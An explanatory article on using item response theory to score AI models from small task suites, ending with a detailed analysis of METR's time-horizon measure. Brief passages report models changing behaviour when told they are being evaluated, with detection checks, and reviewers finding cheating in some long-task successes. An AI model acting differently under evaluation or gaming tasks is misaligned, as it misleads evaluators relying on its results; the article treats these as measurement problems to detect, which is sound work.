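Suppose all 60 candidate tasks have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 30 tasks with the highest estimates will have an average estimated discrimination of about 1.2. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the designer will overestimate it by about 46%. For a model whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty, the designer will calculate a standard error of 0.30 when the true one is 0.37.

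Hambleton and Jones reported this problem in 1994 for tests assembled from a bank of questions. It was worse when the estimates came from fewer people (400 in their smaller samples) and when the bank was large relative to the test. In 2000, Willem van der Linden and Cornelis Glas extended the finding to *adaptive tests*, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. The computer kept picking questions whose properties had been estimated from small samples. For a 20-question test, a bank of 1,200 questions sometimes produced larger errors in estimated ability than a smaller bank did.

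Olea and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect. They simulated banks of 197 and 788 questions modelled on a real test of English grammar, and estimated each question's properties from the answers of 500 or 1,000 simulated people. They gave 20-question tests to 1,000 simulated test takers at each of nine levels of ability. In one version, they chose the question with the most estimated information at each step, and in the other they chose questions at random.

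With the larger bank and 500 people, discrimination was overestimated for more than 90% of the questions chosen at some mid-range abilities, compared with about half when questions were chosen at random. Across a wide range of abilities, the calculated information was 12% to 24% too high with 1,000 people and about 30% too high with 500, approaching 40% at one point. An excess of 40% makes the standard error about 15% too small. When questions were chosen at random, the problem was much smaller and affected a narrower range of abilities.

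The adaptive tests were still more accurate than random ones of the same length, but by less than their own figures suggested. Choosing questions only by how well their difficulty matched the test taker almost eliminated the exaggeration, but it made the ability estimates less accurate. A compromise method chose questions nearly at random at first and relied more on information as the test went on. It reduced the exaggeration without making the estimates less accurate.

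The comparison applies to a designer of an AI test who picks a few dozen tasks from a large pool because they seemed to separate existing models well. The exaggeration could be larger than in these simulations, since the designer may have results from 20 or 30 models instead of 500 people. The comparison applies less directly to most current suites, which give every model the same tasks. Their designers usually select tasks for difficulty, and the main risk then is regression to the mean.

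In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, Van der Linden and Glas proposed using cross-validation, which checks a choice against data not used to make it. Someone designing an AI test could choose tasks using results from half the available models, then estimate each task's discrimination again from the other half. With 30 models, each task's new estimate would rest on only 15 results, so it would avoid the selection bias but be very imprecise.

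## Applying item response theory to language models

Item response theory needs results from several test takers before it can place any of them on a scale. For AI models, the evaluator starts with a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. Twelve models and 30 tasks give 360 results. The analysis then takes four steps.

1. Fit the table. Software starts with a guess at the abilities, finds the task difficulties that best explain the results, finds better abilities given those difficulties, and repeats until the numbers settle. The two-parameter model also estimates each task's discrimination.
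2. Fix the scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so the evaluator has to choose one, often the average ability.
3. Check the fit. The evaluator can hide some of the results and see how well the fitted model predicts them, or fit two halves of the models separately and compare the task difficulties.
4. Score a new model. The evaluator holds the task difficulties fixed and finds the ability that best explains the new model's results.

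Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the standard error from the last step leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated task parameters. It is therefore too small, especially when those parameters are estimated from few models.

The common scale allows comparisons between models that attempted different tasks. Suppose model F passes 10 of 15 tasks of difficulty 0, and model G passes 8 of 15 tasks of difficulty 1. F has the higher pass rate, 67% against 53%. But under the one-parameter model, G has the higher estimated ability, 1 + ln(8/7), or 1.13, against ln(10/5), or 0.69, for F. The gap of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.75, so chance could easily explain it.

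*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated incomplete tables of results for 8 to 12 systems. Item response theory recovered the truth from these tables, where simple averages were badly wrong. But the simulated results came from the same two-parameter model that the analysis fitted, which favours item response theory.

### Short tests from large pools

Most applications to language models so far try to replace a long test with a short one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built an adaptive test to do this. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on each of six question sets, including MMLU. They then tested six other models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. Every test began with the same question. After that, the computer always chose the question with the most information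 at the current ability estimate, which meant a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake.

The table compares this method, Fluid Benchmarking, with choosing questions at random. Rank error is the average distance between a version's rank on one question set and its rank on another set meant to test the same ability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from one saved version to the next, relative to the overall gain. Lower is better for both.

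| Measure | Questions | Random, percentage correct | Random, ability | Adaptive, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in ranks, and choosing questions adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. These results partly answer critics who wrote in 2024 of a "false promise of item response theory" because short tests built with it gave noisier scores during training. Hofmann and colleagues saw the same noise in two such tests and blame it on giving every model the same fixed set of questions.

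Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also found that choosing prompts adaptively helps less as the test grows. They collected the responses of 192 models to eight sets of safety prompts. On three of the sets, ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight sets.

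These sets held between 200 and 1,318 prompts, and a suite of 30 offers far less choice. The earlier suite has ten tasks each at difficulties 0, 2 and 4, all with a discrimination of 1. For a model of ability 2, running all 30 tasks gives a standard error of 0.47. Running only the ten tasks at difficulty 2 gives 0.63, and running ten random tasks gives about 0.81. Choosing the ten tasks well would save two thirds of the computation, which matters when an agent takes hours over each run, but the estimate would be less precise than one from running all 30 tasks once.

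### Wrong answer keys and odd patterns of results

A fitted item response model can also help evaluators find broken tasks. Stronger language models are normally more likely to give the answer in the key, but they may be less likely to do so when the key is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted each question twice, once assuming that the chance of matching the key approaches 100% at high ability and once assuming that it approaches zero. They ranked questions by how much better the second version fitted.

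The analysis used results from 114 models on 20,986 questions with fixed answer options. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after considering the opinions of several strong models, so errors that strong models share could inflate the figure. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, without any fitting.

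The method gets worse with fewer models. Of the top 100 questions, 98% had wrong keys when all 114 models were used, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simple disagreement did slightly better, at 75%.

The method also cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a tempting wrong answer on which strong models agree. Hard suites pose a further problem because the method relies on weak models sometimes matching a wrong key, which rarely happens when a task requires a written answer or a working program. A task with a wrong key then produces the same results as a very hard task.

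Adaptive testing tends to skip questions with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key usually lowers a question's discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per test with adaptive selection and 0.75 with random selection. A designer with only 30 tasks has too few to discard any and would have to repair the broken ones.

The same reasoning can flag a model with suspicious results, such as failing easy tasks but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, either on every prompt or only on certain ones. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, a check for improbable patterns caught at least 90% of the models that changed their behaviour only on certain prompts, but only 35% of those that changed it on every prompt, because uniform caution looks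 like a different level of ability. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. The pattern check used 196 prompts, so it would have much less data with 30 tasks.

### Telling models apart by how they succeed

When several models pass the same task, the records of their work may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether those records predict performance on harder tasks. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They called a task saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group had all passed it. They used the remaining, unsaturated tasks to measure the ability they were trying to predict.

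The prediction methods used only successful runs on saturated tasks. In the best method, a language model read two correct solutions to the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons among the earlier models, whose abilities they already knew, to work out how to convert these judgements into differences in ability.

For 16 newer models, the mean squared error in predicted ability was 0.26, averaged over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group had an error of 1.37. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. The baseline is easy to beat because newer models are usually better than older ones. A forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat. The improvement over the baseline was statistically clear in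 coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science.

The method failed when models began to write out long chains of working before answering. The first of these *reasoning models*, from early 2025, were 2.1 to 3.0 units better at mathematics than the judge's comparisons implied. Hiding the working reduced the squared error by only about half.

Item response theory is useful for a small suite because it can extract far more information from 27 successful runs than their count alone. But converting those results into an ability estimate depends on earlier models' measured results on harder tasks. If the suite has no harder tasks left, the evaluator has to find them elsewhere.

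### Tasks that no model passes

If every model fails a task, the best estimate of the task's difficulty is infinite, as is the best estimate of ability for a model with a perfect score. Suppose ten unrelated models of ability 2 each fail a task once. Under the one-parameter model, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the task's difficulty is at least 3.05. The failures set no upper limit, so the difficulty could be 4 or 40, or the task could be broken.

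Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped prompts on which all models got the same result, since these don't help distinguish the models. This matters little with 5,000 prompts, but on a new hard suite it could remove a third of the tasks, and those are the ones needed to measure the next model. Hofmann and colleagues kept such questions, and their fit in effect gave them all the same maximum difficulty. They warn that a model stronger than all the earlier ones will quickly reach these questions, whose difficulties can't be distinguished using the fit.

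A prior gives tasks that no earlier model has passed a finite difficulty, but that difficulty then comes largely from the prior, and the choice of prior can change a new model's score a great deal. Suppose 20 of 30 tasks have difficulty 0 and no earlier model has passed the other ten. A new model passes all 20 and four of the ten. Its estimated ability is 3.0 if the evaluator assumed a difficulty of 3 for the unsolved tasks, and 4.7 if the evaluator assumed 5. Refitting with the new results doesn't show which estimate is right, because those results put only a lower limit on the new model's lead over the old ones.

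*Fractional-response models* are a partial remedy for multiple-choice tasks. They replace each pass or failure with the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. A probability of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a pass and 0.7 of a failure. Two questions that every model gets wrong can then have different difficulty estimates, because the models may give the right answer a 30% chance on one and 2% on the other. But Takayama and Shimizu note that some developers don't release these probabilities, and that a model which reasons before answering may have no usable one. There is also no such probability for an agent that spends hours writing a program.

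### Few models, many of them related

Difficulty estimates become more precise with more models, just as ability estimates become more precise with more tasks. If n unrelated models each have a 50% chance of passing a task, and the analyst knows their abilities, the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty is 2/√n. That is 0.58 for 12 models and 0.20 for 100. On a hard task, only the few strongest models have a chance close to 50%. A model whose ability is 3 units below the task's difficulty provides less than a fifth as much information as a model with a 50% chance, because it nearly always fails.

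*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of fitting item response models under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real tests. The classical methods could become impractical on very large tests. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were far from normally distributed.

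Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Land and Bikel excluded models whose results closely matched another's, and still concluded that their 114 models provided less information than 114 independent ones would. In the October study of saturated tasks, the eight models from early 2026 came from five developers. The formula for families of tasks gives a rough estimate of the loss. If 30 models come in families of five, with a resemblance of 0.5 within each family, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 4, or 3, and the 30 models provide about as much information as ten unrelated ones.

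Running the same models more times reduces run-to-run noise, but it doesn't show how hard the task would be for a different model.

Priors help more. A prior on discrimination stops a task from getting an extreme estimate just because it happened to separate a few models perfectly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half against the other. On two prompt sets, these prompts kept only 28% and 38% of their estimated discrimination without priors, and 68% and 76% with them. Priors therefore made the estimates more stable, but the selected prompts still lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination. The study also had about 190 models, many more than most hard suites have. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*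 (2026) also uses priors to steady a fit with many tasks and few models.

Answer probabilities can also make up for a shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 models for which only passes and failures were recorded. Adding 50 models with answer probabilities improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with passes and failures. They assumed that probabilities have the same average as single answers but vary less, which may not hold for real tests.

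### Uneven strengths

A single ability scale works only if models that are better at one task tend to be better at the others. This was not true of the safety tests. One dimension explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight sets, while three dimensions explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests often did badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a single safety score would hide this trade-off.

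Ability tests can have the same problem. Takayama and Shimizu examined MMLU by subject and found that one dimension accounted for about 64% of the variance among the high-school psychology questions, but only 26% among the abstract algebra questions.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a more flexible model that gives each language model and each task a position in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of a pass. For 12 language models and 30 tasks, the one-parameter model has about 42 numbers to estimate from 360 passes and failures, and two-dimensional positions would add 84 numbers. Even with 102 language models, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from item response models with several dimensions, and also from a single scale for all six question sets, so they fitted each set separately. Splitting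 a suite of 30 tasks by topic would leave only a handful on each scale.

### Whether old difficulties suit new models

Scoring a new model with fixed difficulties assumes that the same tasks are hard for it as for the older models. A new training method could break this assumption by making some tasks much easier and leaving others unchanged. The October study can't show how often this happens, because it fitted one difficulty per task across models from all periods.

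In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 102 language models on the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. Estimates of which problems were hard agreed moderately across languages (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1), but estimates of which had high discrimination agreed very little (about 0.18). If discrimination changes this much when only the language changes, choosing tasks for high discrimination among older models is risky, because those tasks may not discriminate as well among newer ones.

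Dhar and colleagues also looked for individual problems whose difficulty had shifted between languages. They used the most stable quarter of the problems as *anchors* to put two languages on one scale, then tested whether each remaining problem was harder or easier than expected. An evaluator could compare older and newer models in the same way, but would need many of both. With eight models in each group, the standard error of a shift is at least 1 unit, so the test could only detect a change in a task's difficulty of about 2 units or more, enough to raise a 50% chance of passing to 88%.

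### Linking suites through shared models

An evaluator can add results from other suites to the table if some models have attempted more than one suite. Suppose four models average 1.5 on the scale of one suite and 0.3 on the scale of another. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty in the second suite puts both on one scale. If each of the four models' abilities has a standard error of 0.5 on each suite, the 1.2 adjustment has a standard error of 0.35. That error shifts every comparison between the suites in the same direction, however many other models there are.

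*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, links many suites in this way to track progress over a longer period than any one suite could cover. The estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method did not use dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the index that Epoch AI built on this work, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index uses a model's highest score on each suite in any setting, so a model tested in more settings may gain an advantage by luck.

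Linking two sets of results through shared models also requires that the models were tested in comparable ways. Takayama and Shimizu linked two public collections of MMLU results through 22 models that appear in both. The same models generally had higher ability estimates in one collection than in the other, largely because one collection recorded passes and failures while the other recorded probabilities. For agents, different time limits or scaffolds could have a similar effect.

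Evaluators also need the results for every task, which many developers don't publish. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository for such records. It fits one scale to three of the repository's datasets and finds that a word-puzzle test has harder and more varied tasks than GPQA-Diamond. It therefore predicts that the puzzles will stay useful for longer.

### A suite of 30 tasks

If every model attempts all 30 tasks equally often, the one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as their pass rates, because its ability estimates depend only on each model's total number of passes. The two-parameter model can change the order by giving more weight to tasks with high discrimination, but a dozen related models are too few to estimate those weights well. Item response theory is more useful when some results are missing, when the evaluator wants to run only the tasks near a model's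 level, or when linking the tasks to larger suites gives better estimates of difficulty.

Even a pooled set of tasks may not separate the top models. The October study combined 117 cybersecurity tasks from two suites, and its ability estimates for the two strongest models of early 2026 were 2.12 ± 0.42 and 1.73 ± 0.37, which overlap.

Item response theory also can't provide evidence about ability beyond the hardest tasks that models have passed. For a model of ability 4 tested on the earlier 30 tasks of difficulty 0, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1.37, and careful fitting can't reduce it. Adding ten tasks of difficulty 4 would reduce it to 0.57.

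## A worked case: METR's time horizon at the end of its task suite

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals take to complete it, rather than fitting it to the results of AI models. A task that no model has passed therefore still has a place on the scale, and a model's ability is measured in hours of human work. This measure, the *time horizon*, is one of the most widely quoted figures for AI progress. By early 2026, the best models had nearly reached the upper limit of the task suite used to calculate it.

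### From passes and failures to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do.

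To find the horizon, METR fits this curve to each model's results:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the chance of passing a task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the formula from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope is fitted for each model rather than each task. METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a standalone task.

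The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. When the slope is this shallow, a small error in the pass rate produces a large error in the horizon. If the model's true pass rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be about 24 hours.

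### A bootstrap in three stages

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that redraws families, tasks and runs in turn:

1. Draw task families at random from the 80 or so in the suite, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

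The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. Reproducing METR's whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits, most of them to compute these intervals. Drawing whole families of tasks accounts for the similarity between related tasks, so the interval applies to other tasks of the same kind as well as to those in the suite. The interval doesn't include errors in the human times or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

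### Where the tasks run out

In early 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have human timings, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

Adding more long tasks to the suite lowered the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than five times the estimate of 12 hours and more than twice the length of the longest task.

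The interval is lopsided because the suite has many tasks shorter than the horizon and very few longer ones. In some bootstrap draws, most of the long tasks happen to be ones that Opus 4.6 passed. The fitted curve then falls only slightly over the suite's range of task lengths and crosses 50% beyond it, where there are no results to constrain the estimate.

With a slope of 0.6 and one run per task, 31 tasks close to the horizon would locate it only to within a factor of about 3 either way, according to a rough calculation from test information. By the same calculation, locating it to within 25% would take about 860 such tasks. At 12 hours each, timing one person on every task would take more than 10,000 hours.

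In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

Cheating also biases results on the longest tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers in a METR report judged at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Any illegitimate successes that reviewers miss inflate the longest time horizons.

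### How much depends on the analysis

As models approach the end of the suite, choices in the analysis that once hardly mattered begin to change the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software subtracted a penalty based on β² from the measure of fit, a form of *regularisation* that METR later called a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake therefore reduced recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to make weak models' horizons too short, because their results come mostly from tasks longer than their horizons.

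The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve. In the March 2026 METR sensitivity analysis, a researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

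The next table shows why. The first curve matches the published horizons for Opus 4.6, and the second matches those from the altered results.

| Human time | Real results (slope 0.6, horizon 12 hours) | Altered results (slope 0.95, horizon 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

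The curves differ by only 2 or 3 points between four and eight hours, too little to detect with a few dozen tasks. They separate clearly at 30 hours, where the suite ends.

The analysis also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon but kept it within the published interval. To compare the methods, the researcher removed one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that the suite is too small to estimate a separate slope for each model.

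Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different assumption, that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 26 models instead of assuming it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, with most of the improvement coming from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the newest models, the finding is more of a warning that longer tasks may not follow the same line.

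They also found that a model's runs on a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if the chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes humans. The GPT-5 results above show the same pattern. This consistency limits how much we can learn from extra runs.

### Five tasks and 40% of the horizon

About 15% of the suite, or 34 tasks, is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

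A handful of tasks account for nearly all of this. Opus 4.5 passed every run on all but six of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did better on five of those six.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law study (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
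| Repairing a model's embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

The improvements add up to less than four tasks' worth of successes in a suite of 228. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks reward repeated optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at that. If so, the successes are real, but the horizon of 12 hours depends heavily on how many optimisation tasks METR happened to include among its longest tasks.

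### Noise in the human times

The fit treats every human time as exact. METR takes the geometric mean (an average on the logarithmic scale) of the times of people who completed the task, or uses a researcher's estimate if nobody did. When METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks, about 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the true length. When it compared estimates with later timings, about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4.

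At the top of the range, errors of this size push the recorded lengths upwards. If researchers estimated the lengths of 20 tasks that all actually take four hours, the highest estimate would typically be about 27 hours. A model that passed that task would get credit for 27 hours of work. This effect, known as the winner's curse, probably makes the longest horizons too long. The 80% horizons are probably too short, because failing a long task whose length was underestimated is recorded as failing a short one.

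The sensitivity analysis estimated the effect of errors in the human times in two ways. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without any noise. With METR's usual curve, it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With one slope for all models, the horizon started lower, and a 6% cut brought it to nearly the same figure, 7 hours 51 minutes. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but SIMEX extrapolates beyond any data, and the researcher could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

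The handling of failed human attempts biases the horizon in the opposite direction. METR ignores these attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The two biases are similar in size, so they make the published horizon of 12 hours less trustworthy but give no clear reason to adjust it up or down.

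### The critics and METR's replies

In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about five. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from that December, pointed out that METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. If a model passes seven of 14 tasks, the Wilson interval for its pass rate is 27% to 73%.

The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. METR still put its horizon at 59 minutes, because it passed none of the six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such material. The subjects of the tasks are also public, and a developer that trained a model heavily on cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises could raise the model's horizon considerably, whether or not it meant to.

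The post also suggested that the logistic curve itself might produce the exponential trend. In reply, a METR researcher fitted a crude straight line instead of the curve, and the trend was still exponential. The researcher attributed the trend to tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans, and to models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. This answers the objection about the curve, but the horizon is still very sensitive to small changes in score. A commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 about 70%, and that Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long.

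In April 2026, other critics complained that the intervals were too wide to separate models that were obviously different, and that METR's chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. They asked why METR had not simply paid for more long tasks.

A METR researcher agreed that the suite had too few tasks to measure Opus 4.6's horizon accurately. The researcher added that most of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which all models share, so differences between models are generally significant even where their intervals overlap. This argument holds for models with similar strengths, but it is weaker for Opus 4.6, because a different choice of tasks could change its gain over Opus 4.5, which came on a few optimisation tasks. Another METR researcher, writing about the measure's limitations, saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR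 puts the usual error at a factor of about 2 in each direction.

More money would not solve the shortage by itself. Collecting even an incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours also depends on colleagues and context, so a self-contained version is less realistic. METR had already tried to address the shortage by building MirrorCode with Epoch AI, a set of tasks in which a model has to rewrite an existing program from scratch. In one task, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI thought would take a human engineer weeks. But the METR researcher said that the tasks were less representative than those already in the suite, and that models had partly saturated the set before it was finished.

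### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The new suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the longer tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do about a week of human work, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

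A working week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, so only the new tasks could support that figure. The figure also depends more on estimated task lengths, which are noisier than measured ones. The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. For instance, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models did come closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier.

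Some critics doubt that the horizon describes real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation goes through Epoch AI's index, so it is not a direct test of METR's measurements. An 80% horizon is also fragile on untidy work, because if a fifth of the jobs at every length are impossible as described, even a perfect model passes only 80%. Still, such problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, and METR has always described its tasks as cleaner than ordinary professional work.

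### The trend and the single model

A large error in one model's horizon can have little effect on the trend, because the trend covers such a wide range of horizons. On the enlarged suite, the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in about 32 months, or one every 5 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half as long, the doubling time would be 5.9 months, and if it were twice as long, 4.3 months.

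ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's full data supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. However, a bias that grows with task length could change the doubling time. Such a bias could arise if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, but this can't be tested with the public data.

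METR measured several models on both the original and the enlarged suite, which gave a direct test of how reliable a single figure is. The table lists their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, from before the regularisation fix.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
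| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Although the two suites share most of their tasks, two of the four estimates changed by more than half. A published horizon is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude, and ranking models with similar horizons means little.

The evidence for a rapid exponential rise since 2019 is strong. Over the period to 2025, both suites gave a doubling time of about 196 days. It is less clear whether progress has sped up. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, but METR attributes part of this change to a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the long tasks that determine the recent part of the trend have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could create or hide an acceleration. The November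 figures do favour an acceleration. At the long-run rate, Cotra expected the best horizon to be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, which is about half a working week.

### What a 99% horizon would need

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use where failures have serious consequences, so readers often ask for a horizon at 99% success. It can be calculated from the fitted curve, but the result is too unreliable to be useful. For the two curves in the earlier table, the 99% horizons are about 20 seconds and about 4 minutes. This twelvefold difference comes from a few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes.

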